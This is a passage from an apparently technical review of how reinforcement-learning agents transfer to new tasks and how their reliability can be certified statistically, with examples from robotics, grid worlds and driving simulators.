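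A small bisimulation distance between two tasks may also fail to guarantee that an unchanged agent will perform well, because the standard bound concerns the best return that any policy could achieve in each task. For example, driving in Boston and driving in an exact mirror image of Boston are identical tasks if the comparison matches left turns in one city with right turns in the other. The best possible driver for each city would do equally well, but the unchanged Boston policy would keep to the right in the mirrored city and meet oncoming traffic.

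### New goals in an unchanged environment

Stronger guarantees are possible when only the goal changes. A taxi company might want the same cars to drive more gently in the same city. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, treat such cases by writing the reward as a weighted sum of features:

$$r(s,a,s') = \phi(s,a,s') \cdot \mathbf{w}$$

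The features $\phi$ describe what happens in a step, such as how far the car got and how smoothly it drove. The weights $\mathbf{w}$ express how much the owner cares about each feature, so a new goal is a new set of weights.

The successor features $\psi^\pi(s,a)$ of a policy $\pi$ are the expected discounted sums of each feature when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi$. They don't depend on the weights $\mathbf{w}$, so once they are stored, the old policy's expected return for a new goal can be calculated with one dot product, $\psi^\pi(s,a) \cdot \mathbf{w}$, without new rollouts.

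An owner with several stored policies can combine them through generalised policy improvement. In each state, the agent looks up the expected return from taking each possible action and then following each stored policy, and takes the action with the highest return under any of them. Barreto and colleagues prove that the combined policy does at least as well as the best stored one from every state. It can do better because it can follow different policies in different states.

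This guarantee weakens by $2e/(1-\gamma)$ if the estimated returns are wrong by up to $e$. At a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of 0.1 points in a return of up to 100 could weaken it by 20 points.

A second theorem compares the combined policy with the best possible policy for the new goal. If the estimates are exact, the loss is at most

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\; \phi_{\max} \; \min_j \lVert \mathbf{w}_{\text{new}} - \mathbf{w}_j \rVert$$

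where $\phi_{\max}$ is the greatest length of the feature vector and the minimum picks out the stored goal whose weights are closest to the new ones.

For example, suppose there are two features, progress and smoothness, with $\phi_{\max} = 1$ and a discount of 0.99. The company has one policy optimal for progress alone, with weights (1, 0), and one optimal for smoothness alone, with weights (0, 1). From the start of a trip, their successor features are (80, 20) and (30, 90). The company now wants weights of (0.95, 0.05).

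The progress policy would earn $0.95 \times 80 + 0.05 \times 20 = 77$ and the smoothness policy 33, so the combined policy earns at least 77. The new weights are 0.071 away from (1, 0), so the theorem limits the loss to about 14 points. The true loss is at most 3.5 points, because no policy can collect more than 80 for progress or 90 for smoothness, and so none can earn more than 80.5.

With weights of (0.5, 0.5), the nearest stored goal is 0.71 away and the theorem allows a loss of 141, which is more than the whole return. The first guarantee still applies, so the combined policy earns at least the smoothness policy's 60 points.

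Barreto and colleagues suggest building a library with a stored policy close to every goal that might come up. Keeping the loss below 10 points in this example would require every possible goal to lie within 0.05 of a stored one. If both weights range from 0 to 1, a simple grid of 225 policies is enough. With five features, the same method needs more than six million.

Their experiments covered much smaller problems. In one, an agent collected good objects and avoided bad ones in four simulated rooms, and the value of each type of object changed every 20,000 steps. Over 250 such tasks, the average return with successor features was more than twice that of an earlier re-use method, which earned about twice as much as ordinary learning. In another, a simulated two-jointed arm trained to reach four target positions also got better at reaching eight others.

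The owner must know that the dynamics haven't changed, which rules out a move to another city. The new goal must be a weighted sum of recorded features, with known weights. This could work for a taxi company that wants a gentler ride, but a language-model agent usually receives its goals in ordinary sentences. A driving policy trained by imitation has no successor features, so the owner would have to train another network to predict them, and nobody could verify its accuracy in every state. The guarantee also covers only the return, in which faster progress can still offset traffic violations.

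### Combining stored agents without training

In *Model reusability in Reinforcement Learning*, Nikookar, Namazi Nia and colleagues (2025) try to solve a new task using only stored training results, and to match the performance of an agent trained on it from scratch. The new task's reward must be a sum or difference of rewards from old tasks, possibly with positive weights. All the tasks share the same states and actions, and each action has only one possible outcome in a given state.

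One example is a program that helps a shopper explore camera reviews by changing the words of a search. The first stored agent learned to reach the most relevant review quickly, and the second learned to cover as many camera features as possible. The new task is to do both. The best route for this task includes a review that is on neither agent's best route, so storing only the two finished policies would lose information.

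Nikookar and colleagues therefore store a graph of everything the agents tried in training. Each state is a node. Each observed move is an arrow, labelled with the task, the action and its Q-value, which is the agent's estimate of the return after that action. What happens next depends on the discount factor:

- With a discount of zero, only the immediate reward counts. The Q-values for the new task are the sums or differences of the old ones, and the program follows the action with the highest value in each state. This is fast.
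- With a discount above zero, the stored values don't determine the new ones exactly. The program works backwards from the goal to calculate an upper and a lower limit for each value, discards actions that can't be best, and compares the remaining routes. The number of routes can grow exponentially with the number of states, and the limits are correct only if the graph contains no loops.

In tests on a grid of cells (64 states by default) and the review task (128 states by default), the exact methods always earned at least as much reward as training from scratch and were 3 to 50 times as fast. In many cases, simple transfer of an old policy failed every time. For deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network replaces the table of Q-values, there is no guarantee, and the re-used agents did not always match new ones.

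When the discount is zero, matching an agent trained from scratch is a weaker result than it sounds, because that agent also ignores future rewards. The proof also assumes that training visited a given move equally often in every task. With the learning rate of 0.1 used in the experiments, a Q-value reaches 65% of its final level after ten visits and 99% after 44, so adding Q-values from uneven training can rank the moves wrongly.

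Nikookar and colleagues argue that weighting the old rewards leaves the best policy unchanged, but this is doubtful when the weights differ. For example, one route might earn 10 on the first task and nothing on the second, while another earns nothing on the first and 8 on the second. The first route is better under equal weights, but doubling the weight of the second task makes the other route better, by 16 to 10. Their programs rescale the stored values before adding them, so they may still find the right route.

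An owner would need a map listing every state, every action's outcome and every reward formula. If the map were complete and had no loops, standard dynamic programming could also find the best route in time proportional to the map's size. The owner of an end-to-end driver doesn't have such a map, because camera images almost never repeat exactly, other road users make outcomes uncertain, and the network doesn't keep a table.

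### What happened in LEVER's grid worlds

*LEVER* (Vitenko, Ibrahim and Amer-Yahia, 2026) builds a complete system on this framework. A user describes a task in words, such as finding the exit quickly and collecting as much gold as possible. A language model splits the request into subtasks, and the system retrieves stored policies whose descriptions match. A separate model, trained on earlier policies and their returns, ranks the candidates. If no single policy is good enough, the system combines several by adding their Q-values. The system does all of this without running any policy in the environment.

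The main experiments used grids of 8 × 8 and 16 × 16 cells containing gold, obstacles, hazards, a lever and an exit. The agent could move in four directions, and its moves were deterministic. Each configuration had five random layouts. For comparison, Vitenko and colleagues trained new agents for 10,000, 50,000 or 100,000 episodes.

With a discount of zero, the combined policies earned returns close to those of the new agents, and sometimes higher, with much less computation. The amount of computation depended heavily on how many combinations the system tried. Keeping the three most promising policies for each subtask captured most of the available gain. Trying every combination often took longer than training a new agent.

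Agents that ignore the future could succeed here because the designers rewarded them along the way, for example for each move towards the exit. With a discount of 0.99, the stored policies took later rewards into account, but the sum of their values didn't include the consequences of switching between them, so performance fell. Re-use also remained competitive for neural-network policies, at a small fraction of the training time on the larger grid, but the returns stayed below those of the best policy in the library.

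The system is also limited by missing transitions, because it can combine Q-values only for moves that all the selected policies have recorded. If no stored agent ever pulled the lever from a certain side, combining their Q-values can't predict what happens. A better way of adding the values would not help, because this limit comes from the design. A driving company could check which situations its training data contain, but it can't list the situations in a new city that are missing from that data.

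### Why success in training guarantees so little

Training one agent on many tasks, as developers often do in the hope of avoiding these problems, does not guarantee that it will handle the next one. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, show that an agent can be perfect on every training task and still do badly on new tasks from the same distribution.

In one example, a robot zookeeper has to find the otters in zoos it hasn't visited. It can look through the enclosure windows, which works 95% of the time, or read a hand-drawn map. It can learn to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so using the map gives the highest return and training favours it. In a new zoo, it may misread the map. If it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, looking through the windows would have been better, even though that was the worse strategy in every training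 zoo.

They also ran an experiment in which an agent had to name the item of clothing in an image and could keep guessing until it was right, with a reward of −1 for each mistake. A standard agent learned to give one fixed answer per image, so when it was wrong about a new image, it repeated that answer for the rest of the episode. Another version tried its second choice next, then its third. Both did equally well in training, but this version did much better on new images.

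The difference can be large, even though it does not appear in the training results. Suppose both agents get 90% of new images right on the first guess, the discount is 0.99 and there is no limit on guesses. The agent that repeats a wrong answer forever loses 100 points on each image it first gets wrong, or 10 points per image on average. With ten possible answers, the agent that never repeats a wrong answer makes at most nine mistakes per image and loses less than 1 point on average.

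Ghosh and colleagues prove that the gap can be arbitrarily large, because a limited set of training tasks is consistent with many possible environments and the agent can't tell which one it is in. The best policy under that uncertainty may explore, remember what failed or choose at random, but ordinary training rewards an agent for acting as if it knew its environment. In one maze game with only 50 training levels, a standard agent's return on new levels fell as training went on and ended up below that of the untrained network. An agent built from four policies, trained to limit their disagreements, avoided this decline.

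Even when tasks are similar and each is easy to solve separately, finding a policy that works across them can take an impractical number of trials in the worst case. Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021) show this in *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?* for tasks with the same states and actions, very similar rewards and dynamics, and a single policy that is nearly optimal from the starting state in all of them. The result holds even for a learner that can try any action in any state without having to travel there first.

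Malik and colleagues conclude that the distance in the simulation lemma is the wrong measure of similarity for this purpose. The lemma is still correct, so their hard cases must involve differences that look small at each step but add up over an episode. They also give a condition under which learning is efficient, at least when actions have deterministic outcomes. One policy has to be nearly optimal in all the tasks from every state, including states a good agent would never enter. In driving, the same policy would have to be nearly the best choice in every city, even after a skid into the wrong lane. An owner couldn't check this even for one city.

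These hardness results concern the search for a policy that generalises. They don't prove that a particular trained agent will fail on the next task. Its owner can look for evidence that it will do well by running it on tasks it hasn't seen, without a formula for the dynamics or access to the network's internal workings.

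## How much testing supports a claim about the next task?

With standard statistics, we can use the number of failures in an agent's test runs to make a claim about its future runs. A few hundred runs without a failure are enough to support a useful claim about one task. Claims about tasks the agent hasn't seen require testing on many different tasks, and they rest on assumptions that the test results alone can't confirm.

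### The zero-failure rule

Suppose an agent repeats one fixed task, such as crossing a particular simulated junction, and each run fails with unknown probability $p$. If the runs are independent, the probability that $n$ runs all succeed is $(1-p)^n$.

A tester wants to claim that $p$ is below 1%. If the claim is false, the chance of $n$ clean runs is at most $0.99^n$. The tester therefore chooses $n$ large enough to make that chance 5% or less:

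$$0.99^n \leq 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

If an agent completes 299 test runs without a failure, a tester can claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 1%. Claiming a rate below 0.1% with the same confidence takes 2,995 clean runs. In general, $n$ clean runs support a 95% confidence claim that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. A tester who wants 99% confidence in the 1% limit needs 459 clean runs.

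The 95% describes the test procedure. An agent that fails 1% of the time or more has at most a 5% chance of passing. The chance that a passing agent is good also depends on how many of the tested agents are bad, so it may not be 95%.

To show that a failure rate is ten times lower, testers need about ten times as many runs, so applying the rule to events as rare as fatal crashes would take an impractical amount of driving. Tests of physical robots are usually far too small to support even modest claims. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual number at 20 to 40 trials. If a robot succeeds in 20 trials out of 20, its true success rate could still be as low as 83.2%, according to a two-sided 95% interval calculated in the survey *Physical AI* (2026).

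### Runs with failures, and runs with scores

When some runs fail, testers can use the Clopper–Pearson bound, which extends the same reasoning. If $k$ of $n$ runs failed, the bound is the value of $p$ at which $k$ or fewer failures would have had only a probability of $\delta$:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} p^i (1-p)^{n-i} = \delta$$

With $k = 0$, this is the zero-failure rule. To support a failure rate below 1% at 95% confidence, a tester needs 473 runs if one of them fails and 628 if two do. The bound is valid for any number of runs, unlike the common textbook approximation based on the normal distribution. After 20 runs without a failure, that approximation puts the failure rate at exactly zero, with no margin of error.

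A return is a number, so it needs a different tool. Hoeffding's inequality applies to any score that always lies between known limits $a$ and $b$. If $m$ independent runs have an average score of $\hat{J}$, the chance that $\hat{J}$ exceeds the true average by $t$ or more is at most $\exp(-2mt^2/(b-a)^2)$. Setting this equal to an allowed error $\beta$ and solving for $t$ gives a lower bound on the true average:

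$$J \;\geq\; \hat{J} - (b-a)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{2m}}$$

If returns can range from 0 to 100 and average 80 over 1,000 runs, Hoeffding's bound implies with 95% confidence that the true average is at least 76.1. Narrowing the margin from 3.9 points to 1 point takes about 15,000 runs. The bound is often much too loose because it uses only the range of possible returns and ignores how much they vary within it. For 299 pass-or-fail runs with no failures, it gives an upper limit of 7.1% on the failure rate, while the zero-failure rule gives 1%.

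### From tested tasks to an unseen one

Thousands of clean runs at one junction provide almost no information about the next junction. Schnitzer and colleagues, whose form of certificate guarantees a required performance $B$ on all but a share $\varepsilon$ of new tasks, compute it by testing on many tasks:

1. Draw $n$ tasks at random from the distribution of tasks that the agent will meet.
2. Run the finished policy many times in each.
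3. For each task, calculate a lower bound on the policy's true performance. Each bound may be wrong with a probability of at most $\beta$.
4. Count the tasks whose lower bound falls below $B$. Call this number $k$.
5. Convert $n$ and $k$ into an upper bound $\varepsilon$ on the share of all new tasks where the policy falls short of $B$.

If the tester knew the policy's exact performance in every sampled task, as some earlier work assumed, the last step would be another Clopper–Pearson calculation, with tasks in place of runs. In practice, the tester has only a lower bound for each task, and some of these bounds may be wrong. With 250 tasks and $\beta = 0.0001$, there is a 2.5% chance that at least one is wrong, which exceeds the 1% error that a certificate with 99% confidence allows.

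Schnitzer and colleagues therefore require only $K$ of the $n-k$ passing bounds to be right, and treat all other tasks as possible failures. The certificate's $\varepsilon$ is the solution of

$$\Pr\big[\text{at most } n-K \text{ of } n \text{ sampled tasks fail}\big] = \frac{\delta}{n+1} - q_K$$

The left side is a binomial probability, calculated as if a share $\varepsilon$ of all tasks fail. The right side is the error allowance that remains after subtracting $q_K$, the chance that fewer than $K$ of the $n-k$ passing bounds are correct. A computer tries every $K$ and keeps the smallest $\varepsilon$, and dividing $\delta$ by $n+1$ accounts for that search.

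### What 250 passing tasks are worth

Suppose all 250 sampled tasks pass and the owner wants 99% confidence, so $\delta = 0.01$. With exactly known performances, the calculation is

$$(1-\varepsilon)^{250} = 0.01 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \varepsilon \approx 1.8\%$$

When the lower bounds come from test runs and $\beta = 0.0001$, the best choice is $K = 248$, which allows two wrong bounds. The error allowance is $0.01/251 \approx 0.0000398$. Subtracting the chance that more than two bounds are wrong, about 0.0000025, leaves 0.0000373. Solving the equation gives $\varepsilon \approx 5.9\%$, so the certificate guarantees the required performance on about 94% of new tasks.

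| Sampled tasks, all passing | Largest failing share, performance known | Largest failing share, $\beta = 0.0001$ |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8.8% | 20.1% |
| 200 | 2.3% | 7.1% |
| 250 | 1.8% | 5.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 1.9% |

More runs of each task can't make up for testing too few tasks. With 50 tasks, even after unlimited runs of each, the agent could still fail on 8.8% of tasks.

If $B$ is a 90% success rate, a task passes after 88 runs without a failure, so testing 250 tasks takes 22,000 runs. A policy with a true success rate of 95% would complete 88 runs without a failure on only about 1% of tasks, so a realistic test needs more runs and must allow some failures. With 1,000 runs per task, roughly 935 successes are enough. An owner with a fast simulator could also choose a smaller $\beta$ before testing. Setting it to one in ten million lowers the failing share from 5.9% to about 4.3%, but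 each task then needs 153 runs without a failure.

The owner also has to fix $B$ before seeing the results. The theorem covers only one chosen threshold, so the guarantee no longer holds if the owner picks the most favorable one afterward.

### How the certificates performed

Schnitzer and colleagues tested the method in four simulated settings, with 99% confidence and $\beta = 0.0001$ throughout.

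- BridgeWorld is a grid where the agent reaches its goal over one of two slippery bridges. The left one makes it slip 20% to 30% of the time and the right one, on a longer route, up to 20%. Each task has its own slip probabilities. They used 200 tasks with 1,000 runs each.
- Cheetah and Walker are simulated running bodies whose mass and size change from task to task, by factors of roughly 0.37 to 2.7.
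- In Zones, a robot with a distance sensor follows instructions about which coloured areas to reach or avoid, and in what order.

For the last three settings, they compared test sizes from 50 tasks with 100 runs each to 200 tasks with 1,000 runs each. To check the certificates, they estimated the true share of passing tasks from ten million runs per setting. No certificate gave a share above that estimate. The certificates came closest to the estimate when the policy passed on nearly all tasks, which is when an owner would consider release. In BridgeWorld, the certificates correctly showed that the right-bridge policy was more reliable.

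Ten repetitions of each test are too few to check a 99% confidence level by experiment, so support for that level comes from the proof. The Cheetah and Walker policies also received the new body's mass and size as inputs, an advantage that a car in a new city would lack.

An earlier method from the same group builds a model of the environment in which every transition probability has an interval instead of a single value, then calculates the worst performance the intervals allow. On BridgeWorld, the new certificates were tighter for the same number of tasks and runs, and the difference grew on a larger grid. The interval method divides its error allowance among all the transitions, so each interval widens as the environment grows. It also needs a finite list of states, which rules out camera images. The newer method uses only the results of runs, so it works equally well for a small table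 and a large neural network.

### Average performance and the next single run

The certificate concerns the policy's average performance in a new task. An average suits a robot that will work in a new warehouse for months, where steady throughput matters more than an occasional mistake. The certificate offers weaker protection when a single failure is unacceptable, because a policy that crashes in 5% of runs in every city still meets a 90% success threshold.

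The 250-task certificate also gives a lower limit on the chance that the next single run succeeds. At least 94.1% of new tasks have a success rate of 90% or more, so the next run on a newly drawn task succeeds with a probability of at least 0.941 × 0.9, or about 85%.

A direct test gives a better figure. The tester draws 250 tasks, runs the policy once in each and, if every run succeeds, can be 99% confident that the chance of failure on the next run is at most 1.8%. Only one run per task counts because, as Schnitzer and colleagues point out, further runs in the same task aren't independent evidence about new ones. This makes the test laborious when setting up a task takes more work than running it. The test also doesn't show where the failures occur. A failure rate of 1.5% could mean that the car has a small chance of failing at every junction, or that it always fails at 1.5% of them.

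### Testing a policy whose workings are hidden

A vendor may sell an agent without revealing its network, training or reward. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) proposes an acceptance test for this case, with telephone-network control as the example. The buyer supplies observations, receives actions and counts failures.

A run counts as a failure if the agent misses the goal or exceeds a safety budget. Scoring these separately can hide a bad policy, because an agent that falls over immediately breaks few safety rules and a reckless one may always reach the goal. GS and colleagues accept a policy only if the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on this combined failure rate is at most 5%. At 90% confidence, that takes 45 runs if none fail, 77 if one fails, or 306 if ten fail. An agent with ten failures therefore needs an observed failure rate of about 3.3% or lower to support a claim of 5%.

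They trained twelve policies, using four algorithms on three simulated robots, and ran each 10,000 times per setting. Ten failed even without added noise.

| Robot and training algorithm | Missed the goal | Exceeded the safety budget | Combined failures | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, TRPO | 1.5% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.9% | Rejected |
| Ant, TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 1.0% | Accepted |
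| Car, PPO | 0.0% | 19.5% | 19.5% | 20.4% | Rejected |
| Car, TRPO-Lagrangian | 1.6% | 3.0% | 4.6% | 5.1% | Rejected |
| Point robot, PPO-Lagrangian | 5.8% | 2.0% | 7.8% | 8.4% | Rejected |
| Point robot, TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.8% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 3.3% | Accepted |

The "Lagrangian" algorithms penalise safety violations in training. The TRPO ant would have looked excellent if judged only on reaching the goal. The TRPO-Lagrangian car's failure rate in the test was below 5%, but not far enough below to support the claim.

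To find the conditions in which a policy is reliable, GS and colleagues added noise to its observations and actions. Each noise level was 0, 5% or 10% of the normal range, giving nine combinations. If each combination had a 10% chance of error, at least one false pass would be fairly likely. They therefore used a Bonferroni correction, which splits the 10% equally among the nine.

Both accepted policies were fragile. Adding 5% Gaussian noise to the observations raised the ant's failure rate from 0.8% to 92% and the point robot's from 2.9% to 39%. The point robot tolerated noise that affected only its actions. Small worst-case disturbances, also tested on a nine-point grid, had less effect, with the ant passing at seven points and the point robot at all nine.

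Results near the limit need careful interpretation. The rejected car passed after the researchers added noise to its actions, more likely by chance than because it improved. GS and colleagues describe it as unreliable when its actions arrive late, yet in their results it passed in seven of nine delayed settings and in none without delay. Their certificates cover the tested grid points, and claims about conditions between those points need a separate argument. Each algorithm produced only one policy per robot, so the results can't be used to rank the algorithms.

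Their reward bounds show that Hoeffding's inequality gives a weak guarantee when the range of possible rewards is much larger than the average reward. The accepted point robot earned an average reward of 21.7, but after 10,000 runs the guaranteed minimum for that average was −278. This deduction of about 300 points implies that they allowed for rewards spanning about 20,000. For the ant, which averaged about 2,860, the same deduction left a useful guarantee of about 2,560.

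### Independent runs and representative tasks

All these formulas assume that runs are independent. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a set of simulated factory tasks, robots carry out one job after another without a reset. A part that one job leaves in the wrong place affects the next, so the whole shift has to count as one observation. *Physical AI* warns that trials on physical robots may also be correlated because they share an operator or a setup.

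Suppose a tester collects 299 runs without a failure, 23 at each of 13 junctions. If the outcome depends entirely on the junction, the tester has only 13 independent results and can claim a failure rate below 21%, rather than the rate below 1% that 299 independent runs would support.

The certificate for new tasks also requires the test tasks to come from the same distribution as the future ones. Someone must therefore list the kinds of task the agent will meet, with their frequencies, and draw test tasks from that list at random, rather than test 250 convenient junctions. If the future distribution differs from the tested one by a total variation distance of $\eta$, the failing share can be as high as $\varepsilon + \eta$. For example, if 10% of journeys in a new city involve situations that the tests never included, the 5.9% limit becomes 15.9%. For a city with traffic on the other side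 of the road, $\eta$ may be close to 1, in which case the old certificate gives no useful limit on failures.

For this reason, Schnitzer and colleagues leave the move from simulation to reality for future work. *PAC-Bayes Control* (2018) trained policies for obstacle avoidance and grasping by minimising an upper bound on their loss in new environments, and it extends the method to test environments from a different distribution. Any such extension needs a limit on how different the new tasks can be, which test results from the old tasks can't supply.

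### Using the same test tasks again

The bounds assume that the tester chose the policy before seeing how it did on the test tasks. But developers often save many versions of an agent during training, test them all and keep the best.

Suppose 20 versions each have a true failure rate of 1%, and the developer will release any that completes 299 clean runs. Each has a 5% chance of passing. If their results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. If the number of versions is known, the developer can correct for this by splitting the 5% error among them. For 20 versions, this only about doubles the requirement, from 299 clean runs to 597. Alternatively, the developer can pick a version using one set of tasks and test only that version on a fresh set.

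Repeated testing is harder to correct for when a developer studies each failure, changes the agent and reruns the same tasks. Later versions depend on earlier results, and training may fit the agent to those particular tasks. After enough rounds, passing every task may show only that the agent has learned the test. The safest approach is to reserve a final set of unused tasks and to replace it after a failed attempt.

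Extending a test after seeing a failure causes a similar error. Suppose a tester plans 299 runs, sees one failure and continues to 473, which would have been enough runs to allow one failure if the tester had chosen that number in advance. An agent that fails exactly 1% of the time has a 7.6% chance of passing this two-stage test, not 5%. Allowing further extensions would raise that chance again.

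Sequential tests avoid this problem because their error limit holds whenever the tester stops. *Physical AI* describes one for comparing robot policies that needed up to 32% fewer trials than a comparable method. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends the approach to graded scores, which give credit for partial progress. According to the survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), graded scores cut the number of hardware trials by about 45%, and in one case showed a difference in 18 trials instead of the 80 that pass-or-fail scoring would have needed. These savings help an owner choosing between an old agent and a replacement, since a fixed-size test needs about 356 trials per policy to tell a 60% success rate from a 70% one. But partial credit is of little use in testing a rule such as never hitting a pedestrian.

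### Combining simulated and real trials

A simulator can produce 22,000 runs overnight, but a certificate based on those runs applies only to the simulator. *SimFoundry* (2026) compares real and simulated results for robots handling household objects. One policy stacked dishes successfully in 100% of real trials but only 34% of simulated ones. Another succeeded in 40% of real trials and no simulated ones. Real and simulated results had a correlation of 0.88 across three policies, so the simulator ranked the policies fairly well, but it estimated their success rates very poorly. It underestimated success here, but another simulator could overestimate it.

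Calibrating a simulator can bring its success rates closer to real ones. *R2S-Eval* (2026) adjusted its simulator to match real recordings, and the largest remaining difference between simulated and real success rates was 7 percentage points. However, each real success rate came from 20 trials. At a rate near 50%, 20 trials leave an uncertainty of about 22 points either way, so the true differences could be much larger or smaller.

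Badithela and colleagues use a few real trials to correct many simulated ones. They draw real setups at random and recreate all of them in simulation. They then carry out $n$ of them on the physical robot as well. If $Y_i$ is a real result and $f_i$ the simulated result for the same setup, the simplest version of the estimate is

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (Y_i - f_i)$$

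The first sum averages $N$ additional simulated runs, and the second corrects the simulator's error. For example, suppose the policy succeeds in 60% of the additional simulated runs. If it succeeds in 80% of the paired trials in reality and 70% in simulation, the estimate is 60% + (80% − 70%) = 70%. The method also gives a confidence interval, which is wider when the simulator is bad but remains valid however bad it is.

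In their experiments, this saved 20% to 25% of the hardware trials. They also report a case in which the simulator was too inaccurate to help. *Sim2Val* (2025) found a far larger saving for self-driving cars. It used 138 real drives through intersections and 781 simulated ones to measure the average closest distance to another vehicle as precisely as 807 real drives would have.

The gap between the two results probably comes from how closely simulation tracked reality. Even with unlimited simulated runs, this kind of correction can remove at most $\rho^2$ of the variance, where $\rho$ is the correlation between paired real and simulated results, so a correlation of 0.5 removes at most a quarter. In *Sim2Val*, the correlation was above 0.9 for measurements that vary smoothly, such as distance.

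Even with a simulator, the number of real trials limits how confidently we can rule out rare failures. Suppose the simulated and real outcomes match in all 138 paired drives. By the zero-failure rule, they could still differ in up to 2.1% of drives, and a mismatch might be a crash that the simulator missed. Running millions more drives in simulation alone can't lower that limit.

An owner can also try to measure the simulator's error directly. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) calculates a statistical limit on the difference between simulated and real dynamics for every state and action, which is close to the quantity used in the simulation lemma. A tight limit requires dense sampling of the states, which is plausible for a small robot but infeasible for city traffic.

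Real trials are risky because they involve running an agent that may be unsafe. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) instead tests a new policy on recordings of an older, trusted one. It gives more weight to recorded actions that the new policy would be more likely to take than the old one, and calculates an upper bound on the new policy's expected safety cost. The bound stays valid as recordings accumulate, so the owner can check it at any time and release the policy as soon as the bound is low enough. The method works only if the trusted policy sometimes takes the actions the new one would take. For example, if a trusted driver never turned across oncoming traffic, its recordings contain no evidence about how safely a new driver makes that turn.

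## How do agents fail when the new task differs from the tasks they were tested on?

A statistical certificate covers only tasks like the ones the testers sampled. To find out how a trained agent handles other tasks, researchers change something about its task and measure how much worse it does. In the most detailed experiments, which use driving simulators, a new road layout or unfamiliar drivers usually reduced performance more than new weather did. Some agents transferred well, but they had first practised with information from the new setting.

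### New weather and a new town in 2017

An early experiment showed that some kinds of change affect agents much more than others. *CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) introduced the driving simulator of that name and used it to compare three driving agents. The modular agent used a neural network to label the camera image and hand-written rules to plan the path. The imitation agent was a single network that copied 14 hours of human driving. The third, also a single network, learned by trial and error over 10 million steps, or about 12 days of driving.

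The researchers prepared all three in Town 1, in four kinds of weather. They then tested them in Town 2, in two new kinds of weather, and in Town 2 with the new weather. In the hardest task, the car had to cross town among other cars and pedestrians within a time limit. It was allowed to ignore traffic lights, and a collision did not end the trip.

| Trips completed in traffic | Modular | Imitation | Trial and error |
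|---|---|---|---|
| Training town and weather | 77% | 83% | 7% |
| New weather | 89% | 82% | 2% |
| New town | 24% | 38% | 2% |
| New town and new weather | 44% | 42% | 4% |

New weather barely affected the imitation driver, and the modular driver improved. Both succeeded less than half as often in the new town, although trips there were about half as long (360 metres on average, compared with 770). The imitation driver hit another car every 0.6 km in the new town, compared with every 3.3 km in the old one, and strayed into the opposite lane every 1.1 km, compared with every 33 km.

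Dosovitskiy and colleagues attribute the difference to the training, which included several kinds of weather but only one town. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by training a driver in several towns. Town 2 also had different textures and 3D models, so the streets' new appearance may have hurt performance as much as their new layout.

An agent can also handle two changes separately but fail when they occur together. On the easiest task, an empty straight road, the modular driver succeeded 92% of the time in the new town and 100% in new weather, but only 50% with both. Its image-labelling network failed in that combination, so the planning rules had no usable road to follow. An owner who tests each change separately could miss a failure like this.

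Driving policies have improved a great deal since then, but the success rate of the 2026 policy from *CORAL* still fell by almost a third in its worst town.

### Boston to Singapore, and Singapore to Boston

Wang and colleagues found that the Boston policy reached its goal in only 56% of rollouts even in Boston, about 14 percentage points above its 42% in Singapore. A policy trained the same way in Singapore succeeded 55% of the time there and 37% in Boston, a drop of about 19 points. Transfer was therefore worse from Singapore to Boston than the reverse, so an owner can't assume that a good result in one direction will hold in the other.

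The two policies also failed differently. In Singapore, the Boston policy mostly drove off the road, which Wang and colleagues link partly to Singapore's narrower lanes. In Boston, the Singapore policy ran out of time in 33% of rollouts and failed with a collision in 11%, compared with 20.5% and about 4% for the Boston policy in Singapore.

Correcting for the side of the road recovered less than two percentage points of the success that policies lost when moved between Boston and Singapore. When Wang and colleagues mirrored the Singapore map so that traffic kept to the right, as it does in Boston, the Boston policy's success rose from 42.3% to 44.0%. Mirroring the Boston map raised the Singapore policy's success from 36.7% to 38.2%. Driving on the wrong side did cause some dramatic crashes. Wang and colleagues attribute the rest of the loss to road shapes, junction layouts, lane widths and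 traffic density.

### When the other drivers are not copies

A policy can also fail on familiar roads if the other drivers behave differently. Distelzweig and colleagues built a benchmark from 2,000 recorded street scenes, half of which they selected for difficult interactions between vehicles. The policy under test controls one car, and one of several traffic models controls the others.

One study tested driving policies that had learned by self-play. The policy trained with a simple reward caused almost no collisions at any stage of training when it drove among copies of itself. Its rate of at-fault collisions was about ten times as high among cars that followed the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that keeps each car in its lane at a safe distance from the one ahead. Training continued to 100 billion agent steps, but the policy did not steadily improve in this unfamiliar traffic. A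 more detailed reward, which also covered comfort and lane position, widened the gap between the two kinds of traffic.

The policy probably failed because it had learned to rely on how copies of itself brake and give way. Hostile traffic does not explain the failure, since cars that follow the Intelligent Driver Model are predictable and cooperative.

The benchmark also scores each drive from 0 to 100. A car gets zero if it causes a collision, leaves the road or misses its goal. Otherwise it earns points for comfort and lane-keeping. On the difficult scenes, the self-play policy and a purely rule-based planner scored as follows.

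| Other traffic | Self-play policy | Rule-based planner |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the self-play policy | 59.5 | 29.1 |
| Aggressive learned drivers | 58.4 | 34.0 |
| Network that imitates human driving | 48.5 | 30.4 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | 46.7 | 24.0 |
| Cautious learned drivers | 44.3 | 16.5 |
| Replayed human recordings | 38.8 | 20.6 |

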